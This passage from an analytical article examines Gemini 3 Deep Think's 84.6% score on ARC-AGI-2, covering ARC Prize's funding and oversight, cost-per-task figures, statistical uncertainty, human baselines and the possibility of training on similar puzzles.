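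The sceptical reader suggested ignoring the exact percentages and looking at the trend, because rising scores would still reflect real progress if companies had always cheated. This works only if cheating has always raised scores by about the same amount. Leaks can accumulate as the same puzzles go out in more tests, so they could raise later scores more than earlier ones.

ARC Prize also did not audit Google's training data. It tests a finished model and checks its answers, so it cannot establish which puzzles the model practised on. Even if the test puzzles stayed completely secret, Google could still have trained the model on many similar ones.

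Most outsiders also could not repeat the test at the time, even on the public puzzles. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering* reported that developers had to apply to an early-access programme to use Deep Think from their own software. Other users needed a Google AI Ultra subscription and could use it only through the Gemini app.

The label rules out a score that Google calculated itself, using puzzles and prompts it chose. ARC Prize said a main reason for the programme was that companies and start-ups were announcing ARC scores that differed in these ways, so readers could not compare them. But keeping the test private means that readers have to trust the people who run it, a problem that Truong, Wang and colleagues raise about private benchmarks in general.

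### Funding and oversight

ARC Prize takes money from AI labs, the kind of company whose models it tests. It began with support from its founders and other individuals. In November 2025 it announced donations from five labs, which it said would go towards ARC-AGI-3 and wider access for researchers. It also accepts free computing credits from labs, which can reduce the cost of testing their models.

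ARC Prize says that donors have no influence over what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes, and get no special access to the hidden puzzles. It lists all donors publicly, so readers can check whether the maker of a high-scoring model is one. The foundation still has a conflict of interest, because it benefits from good relations with the labs and needs their cooperation to test models before release.

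The rules for individuals are stricter. Board members and staff must disclose shares, advisory roles and past or future jobs at any company whose models ARC Prize tests, and must stay out of decisions about testing those models or publishing their results. On a plain reading, this rule would keep Chollet, a former Google researcher, out of such decisions about Deep Think.

An academic panel reviews the testing method. It started in November 2025 with four members: the psychologist Todd Gureckis and the computer scientists Guy Van den Broeck, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra. The November 2026 policy lists all of them except Van den Broeck. ARC Prize originally said the panel would "audit and validate" its methods. The later policy describes a high-level review that does not cover every result, so the panel may not have checked the 84.6%.

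If ARC Prize suspects that someone has targeted its hidden puzzles or manipulated a result, its board investigates with advice from the panel. The board can remove the score, announce the removal and ban the company from future tests. A ban would embarrass a company that advertises its ARC scores, but ARC Prize would first have to find the violation, and a secret copy of the puzzles on a company's own servers would be very hard to detect.

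## What the cost of $13.62 per task measures

The $13.62 is what a customer paying a public per-token price would have spent on each puzzle in ARC Prize's test. It doesn't measure Google's cost of running its servers or what a subscriber paid to use Deep Think.

### How ARC Prize calculates the cost

ARC Prize multiplies the number of tokens a model used by the price per token, then divides the total by the number of tasks. It uses public retail rates "rather than a provider's internal margins or raw cost of goods". Companies rarely disclose what it costs them to answer a question.

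An older result illustrates how cost per task is calculated, because ARC Prize published its token counts. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested the preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists 5.7 billion tokens for the larger of the two runs. At $80 per million tokens, that comes to $456,000, or $4,560 per task.

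The $13.62 is an average over all tasks, including those Deep Think failed. It solved 84.6% of them, so the cost per solved task was about $16.10.

Technical problems can also raise the cost per task. Land's program cost $19.69 per task on the public set and $38.99 on the semi-private set, although the two sets are about equally hard. Land attributes the gap to requests that failed and had to be sent again. Deep Think's cost also comes from a single run, so it could include some repeated requests.

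### Which price applied to Deep Think

Google offered Deep Think only by subscription or early access in February 2026, so it had no ordinary retail price per token. Converting a subscription fee into a cost per puzzle requires knowing how much the subscriber uses the service.

ARC Prize probably used the price of the underlying model instead. Its leaderboard has a note saying that costs are provisional and based on Gemini 3 Pro prices. The note fits the February system less well than the November preview, because Google released the February system on the day the score came out. But ARC Prize kept the note after the February test, and it was still there in June 2026. The available evidence does not show which price ARC Prize used to calculate the $13.62.

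Google charged the same for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, so it would not matter which model's price ARC Prize used. On the day Gemini 3 Pro came out, Kellogg (2025) relayed a price of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, with higher rates above 200,000 tokens.

At $12 per million output tokens, $13.62 pays for about 1.1 million tokens per puzzle, roughly the length of eight novels. Nearly all of that is the model's reasoning, because even a puzzle with eight grids of the maximum size has only 7,200 cells, which would cost about three cents to read at two tokens per cell. Gemini 3.1 Pro's $0.96 per task corresponds to about 80,000 output tokens, so Deep Think wrote about 14 times as much as the base model. If ARC Prize charged a higher rate for Deep Think, it wrote fewer tokens than this.

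The November preview cost far more, at $77 per task on ARC-AGI-2 according to TBPN Digest's *Google launches Gemini 3 doubling state of the art* (2025). That comes to about $9,240 for the whole test, just under ARC Prize's $10,000 limit. At the Gemini 3 Pro price, $77 buys about 6.4 million output tokens.

The cost of Deep Think therefore fell by 82% while its score rose by 39.5 points. If ARC Prize used the same price per token both times, the new system generated less than a fifth as many tokens, and Google did not get the higher score by having it reason for longer. The cost on ARC-AGI-1 fell by a similar proportion, to $7.17 from $44.26, a figure that *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) qualifies with "presumably". But a lower price per token would also reduce both costs by similar proportions, so the drops only suggest that Deep Think generated fewer tokens.

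### Scores and costs side by side

The table lists systems from late 2025 and early 2026, plus the o3 preview for historical comparison. The figures for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning level come from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, and those for GPT-5.2 Pro and Poetiq's harness come from Land. The last column shows the cost per task divided by the score.

| System | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
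|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-AGI-2** | | | |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 | $16.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 | $1.25 |
| Land's program | 72.9% | $38.99 | $53.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% | $3.47 | $5.01 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 | $29.00 |
| Poetiq's harness with Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 | $56.61 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning level | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.59 |
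| Gemini 3 Deep Think, November 2025 preview | 45.1% | $77 | $171 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | $0.81 | $2.60 |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 competition | 24.0% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Human testers, average | 60% | $17 | $28 |
| **ARC-AGI-1** | | | |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% | $4,560 | $5,211 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples per task | 75.7% | $26 | $35 |

NVARC's result is not strictly comparable with the others because it comes from the private set and its cost is for computing time rather than tokens.

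Cost per solved task is a poor basis for ranking, because a system can do well by cheaply answering only the easiest puzzles. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) instead treats progress as a Pareto problem, in which a system stands out if no other system is both cheaper and at least as accurate. Only four of the AI systems listed for ARC-AGI-2 pass this test: NVARC, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the February Deep Think. Gemini 3.1 Pro was both cheaper and more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6, both versions of GPT-5.2, Land's program and Poetiq's harness. Deep Think passes because nothing else in the table scored as high.

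### The price of the last nine tasks

Gemini 3.1 Pro's whole run cost about $115 and Deep Think's about $1,634. Deep Think scored 7.5 points higher, equivalent to solving nine more tasks, for an extra $1,519. That is about $169 per additional task, compared with an average of $1.25 for each task Gemini 3.1 Pro solved.

The same calculation is possible for other cases in which extra computation improved a model's score:

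| Comparison | Points gained | Extra cost per task | Cost per additional task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 22.9 | $29.76 | about $130 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think | 7.5 | $12.66 | about $169 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Deep Think | 14.0 | $76.19 | about $544 |
| o3 preview with 1,024 samples instead of 6 (ARC-AGI-1) | 11.8 | $4,533 | about $38,400 |

By this measure the February Deep Think was much better value than the November version, even though the puzzles left for it to solve were probably harder. It was slightly worse value than Poetiq's harness, but the harness was improving a weaker model.

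The $169 figure is sensitive to luck. If Deep Think's real advantage were five tasks instead of nine, each additional task would have cost about $304, and if it were thirteen, about $117.

The figure is also high because Deep Think reasoned at length about some 92 puzzles that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a cheaper model, could already solve. If a customer knew which 27 or so of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were wrong and sent only those puzzles to Deep Think, they would pay about $374 extra at the average cost per puzzle. That is $42 for each of the nine additional puzzles solved. The actual cost would be somewhat higher, because hard puzzles tend to use more tokens.

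Customers do not know which answers are wrong, but agreement between several attempts is a useful clue. Land's program stops early if its first candidate answers agree and runs its more expensive methods only if they do not. On ARC-AGI-1, where early agreement is more common, the program scored 94.5% at $11.40 per task, less than a third of its cost on ARC-AGI-2.

### What a human solver costs

ARC Prize puts the human cost at $17 per task. The foundation calculated this from what it paid its testers, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. Chollet and colleagues report that testers received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved.

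ARC Prize gave the same cost, $17 per task, for the average tester, who scored 60%, and for the whole human panel, which scored 100%. The $17 seems to pay for one person's attempt. If so, it is too low for the panel, because at least two people attempted every task and as many as ten attempted some, according to Chollet and colleagues. The panel's perfect score would have cost at least $34 per task.

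Deep Think cost $13.62 per task, 20% less than a human tester. Cheaper models had already undercut people, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* called GPT-5.2's cost of only $1.90 per task remarkable. These comparisons depend heavily on how human work is priced. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei et al., 2026) put the human cost at $0.30 to $0.60 per task, which would make Deep Think 23 to 45 times as expensive as a person.

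ARC Prize later suggested a much lower figure for the human cost in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of a later OpenAI model on the foundation's next benchmark. According to the analysis, most of a tester's fee pays for time and willingness to take part, and the brain's energy is a closer equivalent to the cost of an AI system. If a brain uses 20 watts and electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, as the analysis assumes, the 300 seconds that a person needs for an ARC-AGI-2 task cost about 0.03 cents. Deep Think cost about 40,000 times as much.

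That comparison favors the human, because a retail price covers chips, buildings, staff and profit as well as energy, while the human figure includes only energy. It would be fairer to use the electricity that Google's servers consumed, but that can't be worked out from the retail price. For someone deciding whether to hire a person or use a model, the relevant figure is wages, and Deep Think's cost was already in the same range.

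### Why ARC Prize counts efficiency as part of intelligence

Costs are worth publishing partly because developers can raise scores by using more computation. The o3 preview scored 75.7% when it produced six samples per task and 87.5% when it produced 1,024. Readers need to know the computing budget to interpret either score. After that result, ARC Prize made efficiency a required part of its reports.

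The foundation also makes the more ambitious claim that efficiency is part of intelligence. With unlimited time and resources, brute-force search could solve the puzzles, but ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that this "would not represent true intelligence", as The Decoder reported. Such a search could give the same answers as a person, so the answers alone cannot show that the person is more intelligent. ARC Prize concludes that the amount of work must matter too. It chose money as its first measure of that work because, as Chollet and colleagues explain, cost is easiest to compare between people and machines.

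A high cost is better understood as a sign that a system may be searching blindly. The example of brute-force search is convincing, but it does not show that cost is part of intelligence. If computing became a million times cheaper, the same search might cost less than a human tester and would still be blind. Similarly, people do not become less intelligent when their wages rise.

Chollet defines intelligence in terms of efficient learning, without reference to money. Every solver in ARC-AGI-2 sees the same few examples of each rule, so the cost per task does not measure how much experience a solver needs.

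ARC Prize makes this distinction for ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver learns unfamiliar games by playing them. The benchmark counts a player's actions to measure how much experience the player needed. A system can learn from less experience than a person and still be expensive to run. In one set-up, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, but the semi-private run with that set-up cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize had paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

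### How well retail prices measure efficiency

Retail prices are partly business decisions, and they can greatly change the estimated cost of a test. ARC Prize has published three estimates for the same smaller run of the o3 preview. The first was about $20 per task. In March 2025 OpenAI had not announced a price for o3, so ARC Prize switched to the price of OpenAI's o1-pro, and the estimate rose to about $200. In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, and the estimate fell to $26. The run used about 335,000 tokens per task, so the implied price per million tokens went from about $60 to $600 and then to $80.

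The philosopher Toby Ord argued that o3's high cost made its result less impressive, and many people replied that the price would soon come down. When Ord checked, the estimate for the larger run had risen tenfold, from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per task (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*).

One line of ARC Prize's o3 table still seems to use the March price. For the smaller run on the public tasks, it lists 111 million tokens and a cost of $66,772, or about $600 per million tokens. At the $80 per million used elsewhere in the table, the run would have cost about $8,900.

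Such changes also distort estimates of how quickly AI is getting cheaper. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.49 per task, about the same score as the o3 preview's smaller run less than a year earlier. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* used an estimate of $200 per task for the o3 run, which implies a 400-fold drop in cost. The current estimate of $26 implies a drop of about 54-fold.

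Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost per task fell 390-fold between the larger o3 run and GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for $11.64 per task. They attribute most of the drop to models no longer producing so many answers in parallel. ARC Prize's figures support this. Each of the o3 preview's 1,024 samples cost about $4.45, less than GPT-5.2 Pro's whole cost per task, so the saving came from needing far fewer samples to reach a high score.

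Costs can differ greatly even between products that share a name. GPT-5.2 Pro cost eight times as much per task as standard GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning level, but scored only 1.3 points higher on ARC-AGI-2. That gap is less than two puzzles and could easily be luck.

Token counts and running time are also flawed measures. Counting tokens favours large models because each of their tokens takes more computation than a small model's. Time understates the computation used when a system works in parallel. The larger o3 run used about 170 times as much computation as the smaller one but took only about 11 times as long, 13.8 minutes per task instead of 1.3.

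Retail prices are most informative when one company charges the same rate for two similar models, because differences in cost then reflect differences in token use. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 19% more per task than Gemini 3 Pro at the same rate, so it generated about 19% more tokens, while its score more than doubled. More reasoning during the test can explain very little of that improvement. Comparisons between companies are less precise, but pricing alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Land's program.

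In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues at the foundation wrote that higher accuracy on these puzzles was now mainly a matter of engineering, while better efficiency still required "fundamental science and new ideas". The best verified system they discussed scored 54% at about $31 per task. A month later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% for about a thirtieth of that cost. Claude Opus 4 had scored only 8.6% in mid-2025 at twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost per task, according to ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best*. Either Google had found new ideas that it did not publish, or efficiency depended less on new ideas than the foundation thought.

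ARC Prize's cost per task also leaves out the cost of training, so a developer can lower the figure by training a model beforehand on many puzzles similar to the test's. NVARC's program cost only $0.20 per task, but Vahdati and colleagues point out that the winning teams of 2025 had needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24%. By Chollet's definition, this practice counts against a system's intelligence, yet it can make the system look more efficient on the leaderboard.

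## How the score compares with other AI systems and with people

When ARC Prize published Deep Think's 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous verified record was 72.9%, 11.7 points lower. ARC Prize had announced that record on 3 February for a program by Johan Land, an independent researcher. Google DeepMind's comparison table shows a larger lead of 15.8 points because it leaves out Land's program. The table compares Deep Think only with Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.8%, GPT-5.2 Thinking at 52.9% and Google's own Gemini 3 Pro at 31.1%.

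| System | Score | Deep Think's lead | In Google's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land's program | 72.9% | 11.7 points | no |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | 15.8 points | yes |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | 30.4 points | no |
| Poetiq's harness with Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | 30.6 points | no |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.9% | 31.7 points | yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 53.5 points | yes |

The cost comparison above used 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, which differs from the score in Google's table by about half a puzzle. The 69.2% probably comes from a different reasoning setting, since Google's table specifies "Max".

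Land's score was on ARC Prize's website, which Google DeepMind used as the source for its ARC-AGI-2 figures. Google may have wanted to compare only models that companies sell. ARC Prize makes a similar distinction. Chollet and colleagues report that in late 2025 it created a separate leaderboard category for software built around commercial models.

That is a sensible way to compare ordinary language models, but it works less well for Deep Think, which uses far more computation per puzzle and may run similar software on Google's servers. Google's table also omits GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's closest equivalent to Deep Think. Google's word "unprecedented" was accurate even if Land's program is counted.

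### How Land's program works

On hard puzzles, language models often agree on the same wrong answer, which a majority vote would then select. Land therefore built a program that produces many different candidate answers and chooses between them by comparing the reasoning behind each:

1. Three models produce up to 29 candidates. GPT-5.2 supplies 21 of them, Gemini 3 supplies seven and Claude Opus 4.5 one. Eight candidates come from reading the grids as text, ten from looking at a picture of them, and eleven from writing code that transforms the input grid.
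2. Three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the candidates together with their reasoning and picks the two most likely answers. A judge may also combine parts of several candidates into a new answer.
3. A judge's first choice earns two points and the second choice one. The two grids with the most points become the program's two attempts.

Combining image, text and code candidates helps because they solve different puzzles. One public task involves finding a small region and zooming in on it. Seven of the ten image candidates solved it, but only one of the eight text candidates and none of the code candidates did. Only code candidates solved another task, which requires tracing edges. Land deliberately distorted the pictures slightly because exact ones gave worse results. The models may have read the exact pictures cell by cell instead of looking at the shapes.

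Of the 167 test grids in the public set, the judges got seven more right than a majority vote would have. In one of these cases, twelve candidates gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and only one was right. A judge found that the candidates used the same main rule and differed only in what happens at the edge of the grid, so it used the two attempts to cover both possibilities.

The 72.9% may understate the program's ability. ARC Prize protected the semi-private puzzles by using a mode of OpenAI's service that keeps no data. This mode also disabled tools, so the code candidates could not test and revise their programs. The service was also unstable at the time, and many requests failed. On the public set, with tools available, the program scored 76.1%, which would reduce Deep Think's lead to 8.5 points, but Land had tuned the program on that set, so the score may be somewhat inflated.

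Land submitted the program on 15 December 2025, so it relied on models older than Deep Think. Claude Opus 4.6 came within about four points of the program's score without any such software and at less than a tenth of the cost. Land had written that the program's advantage over single models would probably shrink as the models improved.

Land confirms that a program's score on each task is the share of the task's test grids it solved. On the public set, the program fully solved 86 tasks, partly solved 11 and failed 23, for a score of 76.1%. Counting only fully solved tasks would give 71.7%. ARC Prize has not published how many tasks Deep Think partly solved.

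### How precise the 84.6% is

The 120 semi-private puzzles are a small sample of the puzzles that ARC Prize could have written. With a different 120 of the same difficulty, Deep Think would probably have scored somewhat higher or lower. The standard error measures the typical size of such differences. For a score *p* on *n* puzzles it is:

```
standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)
               = √(0.846 × 0.154 / 120)
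               = 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points
```

The 95% range is roughly 78% to 91%, or about two standard errors in each direction. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to scores near the top of the scale, gives 77% to 90%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that a model released five months later scored 90.4%, which is within the first range.

The calculation treats every puzzle as solved or failed, but puzzles can earn partial credit, which makes the real error a little smaller. In Land's public results, for example, the error is 3.6 points instead of 3.9.

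If ARC Prize reran Deep Think on the same 120 puzzles, the score would probably vary less, because a system solves some puzzles every time and others never. Suppose Deep Think always solved 90 of them, never solved seven, and had an even chance on each of the other 23. Its average score would be 84.6%, with a standard error of 2.0 points. The larger figure of 3.3 points is the right one for judging how well Deep Think solves puzzles of this kind in general.

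Both scores in a comparison are uncertain. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Claude Opus 4.6's score has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the difference between its score and Deep Think's has a standard error of about 5.4. Deep Think's lead of 15.8 points is about 2.9 times that. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large in about one of every 300 comparisons.

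Deep Think's lead over Land's program is 2.2 standard errors, a gap that would arise by chance in about one in 40 comparisons. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 77.1% a week later, is only 1.5 standard errors, which would arise by chance in about one in seven. On this calculation, Deep Think was very probably better than Claude Opus 4.6 and probably better than Land's program, but the evidence that it was better than its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is weak.

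ARC Prize runs many systems once each, so a record score is also more likely to come from a lucky run than an unlucky one.

### Why it matters that the systems faced the same puzzles

All the systems received the same 120 puzzles, but the comparisons above treat each system as if it had received its own random selection. Puzzles that happened to be easy would have raised every score, so much of this luck cancels out in a comparison between two systems. The comparison then depends only on the puzzles that one system solved and the other did not.

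Let *b* be the number of puzzles that only Deep Think solved and *c* the number that only its rival solved. Deep Think's lead is *b* − *c* puzzles, and the standard error of that lead, also in puzzles, is:

```
√(b + c − (b − c)² / 120)
```

Gemini 3.1 Pro was nine puzzles behind Deep Think. If it solved no puzzles that Deep Think missed, the lead is 3.1 standard errors. If it solved ten that Deep Think missed, then Deep Think solved 19 that it missed, and the same nine-puzzle lead is only 1.7 standard errors.

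The table shows the lead in standard errors under different assumptions about *c*, rounding scores to whole puzzles.

| Rival | Independent runs | Rival alone solved 10 | Rival alone solved 5 | Rival alone solved 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Land's program | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

The independent figures are probably too low, because a puzzle that is hard for one system tends to be hard for others. This applies especially to Gemini 3.1 Pro, since Deep Think runs on that model and the two probably fail many of the same puzzles. Land's program may share fewer failures with Deep Think, because it was designed to find answers that single models miss.

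Outsiders cannot do this calculation because ARC Prize does not publish which semi-private puzzles each system solved. ARC Prize could make it possible by publishing *b* and *c* for each pair of systems, which would not reveal any puzzle's content.

### How ARC Prize tested people

The human figures come from a study that ARC Prize ran between November 2024 and May 2025, mostly in San Diego. Chollet and colleagues report that 407 people took part in 515 sessions of 90 minutes. Up to 34 people at a time sat in a conference room, each working alone at a computer. After a short survey and a tutorial on the software, each person received puzzles in random order.

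The participants came from a range of occupations and had no special training for the test. Their results varied a lot, but weren't clearly related to occupation or self-reported experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles.

The human participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 different test grids, many of them from tasks that ARC Prize later rejected. That is about 33 attempts per person, so a typical participant saw only a fraction of the candidate puzzles. Chollet and colleagues say that about nine or ten people tried each task on average, while the technical report gives a range of two to ten for the tasks that ARC Prize kept.

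A task could enter the benchmark only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. For tasks with several test grids, solving one of them was enough at this stage. ARC Prize later had two outside testers complete every evaluation task as a further check.

The median attempt took 2.3 minutes, and the median successful attempt took 2.2. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a figure of 300 seconds (5 minutes) per task. That cannot be the study's average for each test grid, because attempts could have averaged at most 3.5 minutes in the session time available, even if participants spent no time on the survey or tutorial. The figure may cover only the harder evaluation tasks, or it may include the time for all of a task's test grids.

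### The two human baselines

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it published two human scores, 100% for the "human panel" and 60% for the average test-taker. The panel score is the share of tasks that at least two people solved, not the score of a group of people who sat the test. It had to be 100% because ARC Prize removed every task that fewer than two people solved.

A panel score like this can be near 100% even when every member scores far lower. If nine people each have an independent 60% chance of solving any given task, 99.6% of the tasks will have at least two solvers.

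ARC-AGI-1 had a more direct measure of what a capable person could do, since two people took its private test and scored 97% and 98%. ARC Prize has not published any individual's score on all 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, which would take far longer than a 90-minute session at the pace of the study's participants.

The average score is a better guide to individual performance, but it depends on which tasks and attempts it includes:

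| Human figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 60% | the average test-taker, as ARC Prize reported at the launch |
| 62% | attempts at all test grids in the study, including those from rejected tasks |
| 66% | attempts at test grids from the tasks that ARC Prize kept |
| 75% | success on the tasks that ARC Prize kept, averaged task by task |
| 100% | tasks that at least two people solved |

The 60% is the most relevant for Deep Think because ARC Prize said at the launch that its ARC-AGI-2 scores came from the semi-private set, which it also used for Deep Think. The 66% and 75% are probably higher because they include tasks from the training set, where ARC Prize put tasks that most people found easy.

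Even the 60% might be too high. By one reading of the study's chart, an average of about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task. That gives a success rate of 60% if eight people tried each task, but only about half if nine or ten did. The difference may depend on what counts as an attempt, because the technical report ignores views of five seconds or less.

The selection of tasks could also have raised the average. If nine people try a task that only one person in nine would solve, there is about a 26% chance that at least two succeed, so some of these tasks will enter the benchmark by luck. Their recorded success rate will be at least double the true rate of one in nine.

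### Whether Deep Think surpassed people

Deep Think scored 24.6 points above the average test-taker's 60%, a gap too large to be luck. Its score also exceeds 75%, the highest of the human averages. Land's program had already passed 60% nine days earlier.

Deep Think scored 15.4 points below the human panel's 100%, which a system could match but not beat. The comparison also sets one system's answers against the best results of several people on each task. The equivalent for AI would be to pool several systems and count every puzzle that at least two of them solved.

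In Land's public results, the program submitted a correct answer for 128 of the 167 test grids (77%), but at least one of its candidates was correct for 144 of the 167 (86%). Scoring the program as a panel, with a grid counted as correct if any candidate was correct, would therefore have added almost ten points without any improvement in the models.

ARC Prize had a good reason to report the 100%, even though it is a poor measure of human ability. The organization looks for tasks that people can solve and AI cannot, so it needs evidence that people can solve them. At least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, so when a system fails one, the puzzle is known to be solvable without a specialist.

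Deep Think failed the equivalent of about 18 such puzzles, so it had not matched everything people could do on the test. But a puzzle that two out of nine people solved is not easy for people. If Deep Think mostly failed puzzles of that kind, it had solved nearly everything that most people could. If it also failed puzzles that almost everyone solved, there was still a gap between what people find easy and what it could do, which is the gap that interests ARC Prize. ARC Prize has both sets of results and could check which puzzles Deep Think failed against how many people solved them, but it has not published the comparison.

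Some of the low human scores could also reflect ambiguity rather than difficulty. In one public task, a key matches symbols to colours, and the test grid could use the key either as in the examples or in reverse. Every model in Land's program used the simpler reading, which was wrong, though Land argues that the examples do not clearly rule it out. A second attempt does not help a solver who notices only one reading, and two attempts may not be enough when there are more than two readings. Later scores above 90% suggest that few of the semi-private tasks are too ambiguous to solve in two attempts.

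ARC Prize faced the same choice of baseline with ARC-AGI-3, a set of games. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls the test "100% solvable by humans", again because at least two people completed every game. But across the 25 public games, people completed the game in only 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. Two of fourteen players completed one game, and all ten players completed another.

ARC Prize first used the second-best human player as the standard for how efficiently a system plays. It then switched to the median player on each level, partly because an unusually efficient or lucky run could distort the standard. The new standard is closer to ARC-AGI-2's average test-taker than to its panel.

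Deep Think's score is also most comparable to the average test-taker's, because both measure how well a single solver does on semi-private puzzles with two attempts at each test grid. By this measure, Deep Think did better than a typical member of the public did in the study.

Differences in test conditions probably lowered the human scores. Unlike Deep Think, participants had a financial reason to abandon difficult puzzles, because they had 90 minutes in total and earned $5 for each task they solved. An average attempt took 2.3 minutes and succeeded 62% of the time, so it was worth about $3.10. Someone who was stuck could therefore expect to earn more by moving on unless they had at least a 62% chance of solving the current puzzle in the next 2.3 minutes.

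An abandoned puzzle also counted as a failed attempt if the participant had looked at it for more than five seconds. The technical report does not separate people who tried hard and failed from people who quickly moved on. If, for example, one attempt in five was a quick skip, an overall success rate of 60% would mean that people solved 75% of the puzzles they seriously tried, still 9.6 points below Deep Think's score.

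The study also cannot show how Deep Think compares with the best human solvers. Participants' accuracy varied widely, and the strongest may have scored above 84.6% on the puzzles they saw. A fair test would give skilled people all 120 semi-private tasks, enough time to finish, and a reason to keep trying on the hard ones.

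## Whether the model reasoned afresh or had trained on similar puzzles

Deep Think did better than the average test-taker on puzzles that ARC Prize had not published, but the score does not show how it solved them. Chollet and colleagues note that critics of AI benchmarks often suspect companies of training models to the test. For ARC-AGI-2, that suspicion could mean three things.

Google might have trained the model on the semi-private tasks, using copies left over from an earlier test. The model might have memorised the public tasks. Or it might have overfitted to the format, by training on so many ARC-style puzzles that few hidden tasks were new to it, even though none of them were in its training data.

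| What the model trained on | Scores this would raise | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The semi-private tasks (a leak) | semi-private | a lower score on equally hard tasks that never left ARC Prize |
| The public tasks (memorisation) | public | a public score well above the semi-private score |
| Very many similar puzzles (format overfitting) | public, semi-private and private | a lower score on puzzles that need similar reasoning but look different |

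ARC Prize could also look for a leak by removing the example pairs from a semi-private task and sending only the test input. A model that had memorised the task might still produce the right grid, while a solver that has to infer the rule would usually fail. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four competition teams later passed 85% on the private set, so scores as high as Deep Think's do not require a leak.

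Memorising public tasks cannot directly explain the 84.6%, because ARC Prize tested Deep Think on other tasks, but it can make scores that companies announce themselves misleading. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that many language models did much worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones, and attributed the gap to contamination. Some of the gap on ARC-AGI-1 has another cause, since ARC Prize says the public tasks in that benchmark are easier.

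Format overfitting is the hardest of these to detect. It raises the scores on all three sets together, so comparing them reveals nothing.

### The colour names in Deep Think's reasoning

ARC Prize's main evidence for format overfitting comes from its test of the earlier Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025. The prompt presented the grids as digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. The model still wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC puzzles show 3 as green and 6 as magenta when displayed to people.

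This is unlikely to be luck, because randomly assigning the ten colours to digits would get both 3 and 6 right only once in 90 tries. The colours also don't come from the usual numbering in computer terminals, where 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data is so well represented in the model that it could recognise the puzzles from the arrangement of the numbers alone.

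The evidence does not show that Google trained the model heavily on ARC puzzles. ARC-AGI-1 has been public since 2019, and a model could learn its colour code from web pages about the benchmark without solving any of the tasks. The code is arbitrary and does little to help solve the puzzles. Training on the published puzzles would not break any rules, since ARC Prize released a thousand of them for that purpose.

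ARC Prize believes that models have overfitted to both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 and that this helps them solve the tasks, but says it cannot measure how much it helps or tell whether the companies intended it. The colour names therefore don't justify subtracting any particular number of points from a score.

They also come from the November system. The February Deep Think probably knew the colours too, because Google based Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro. But *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's April 2026 paper, uses the same example and adds none from the newer system.

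The November system recognised ARC puzzles but scored only 45.1%, so the familiarity shown by the colours was not enough to reach 84.6%. If practice on similar puzzles explains the rise, Google must have added much more of it between the two releases or made better use of it.

### How a lab could cover the space of puzzles

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to produce that practice:

1. A model generates new puzzles in the ARC format.
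2. The model tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers and discards the failures.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
5. The improved model starts again at the first step.

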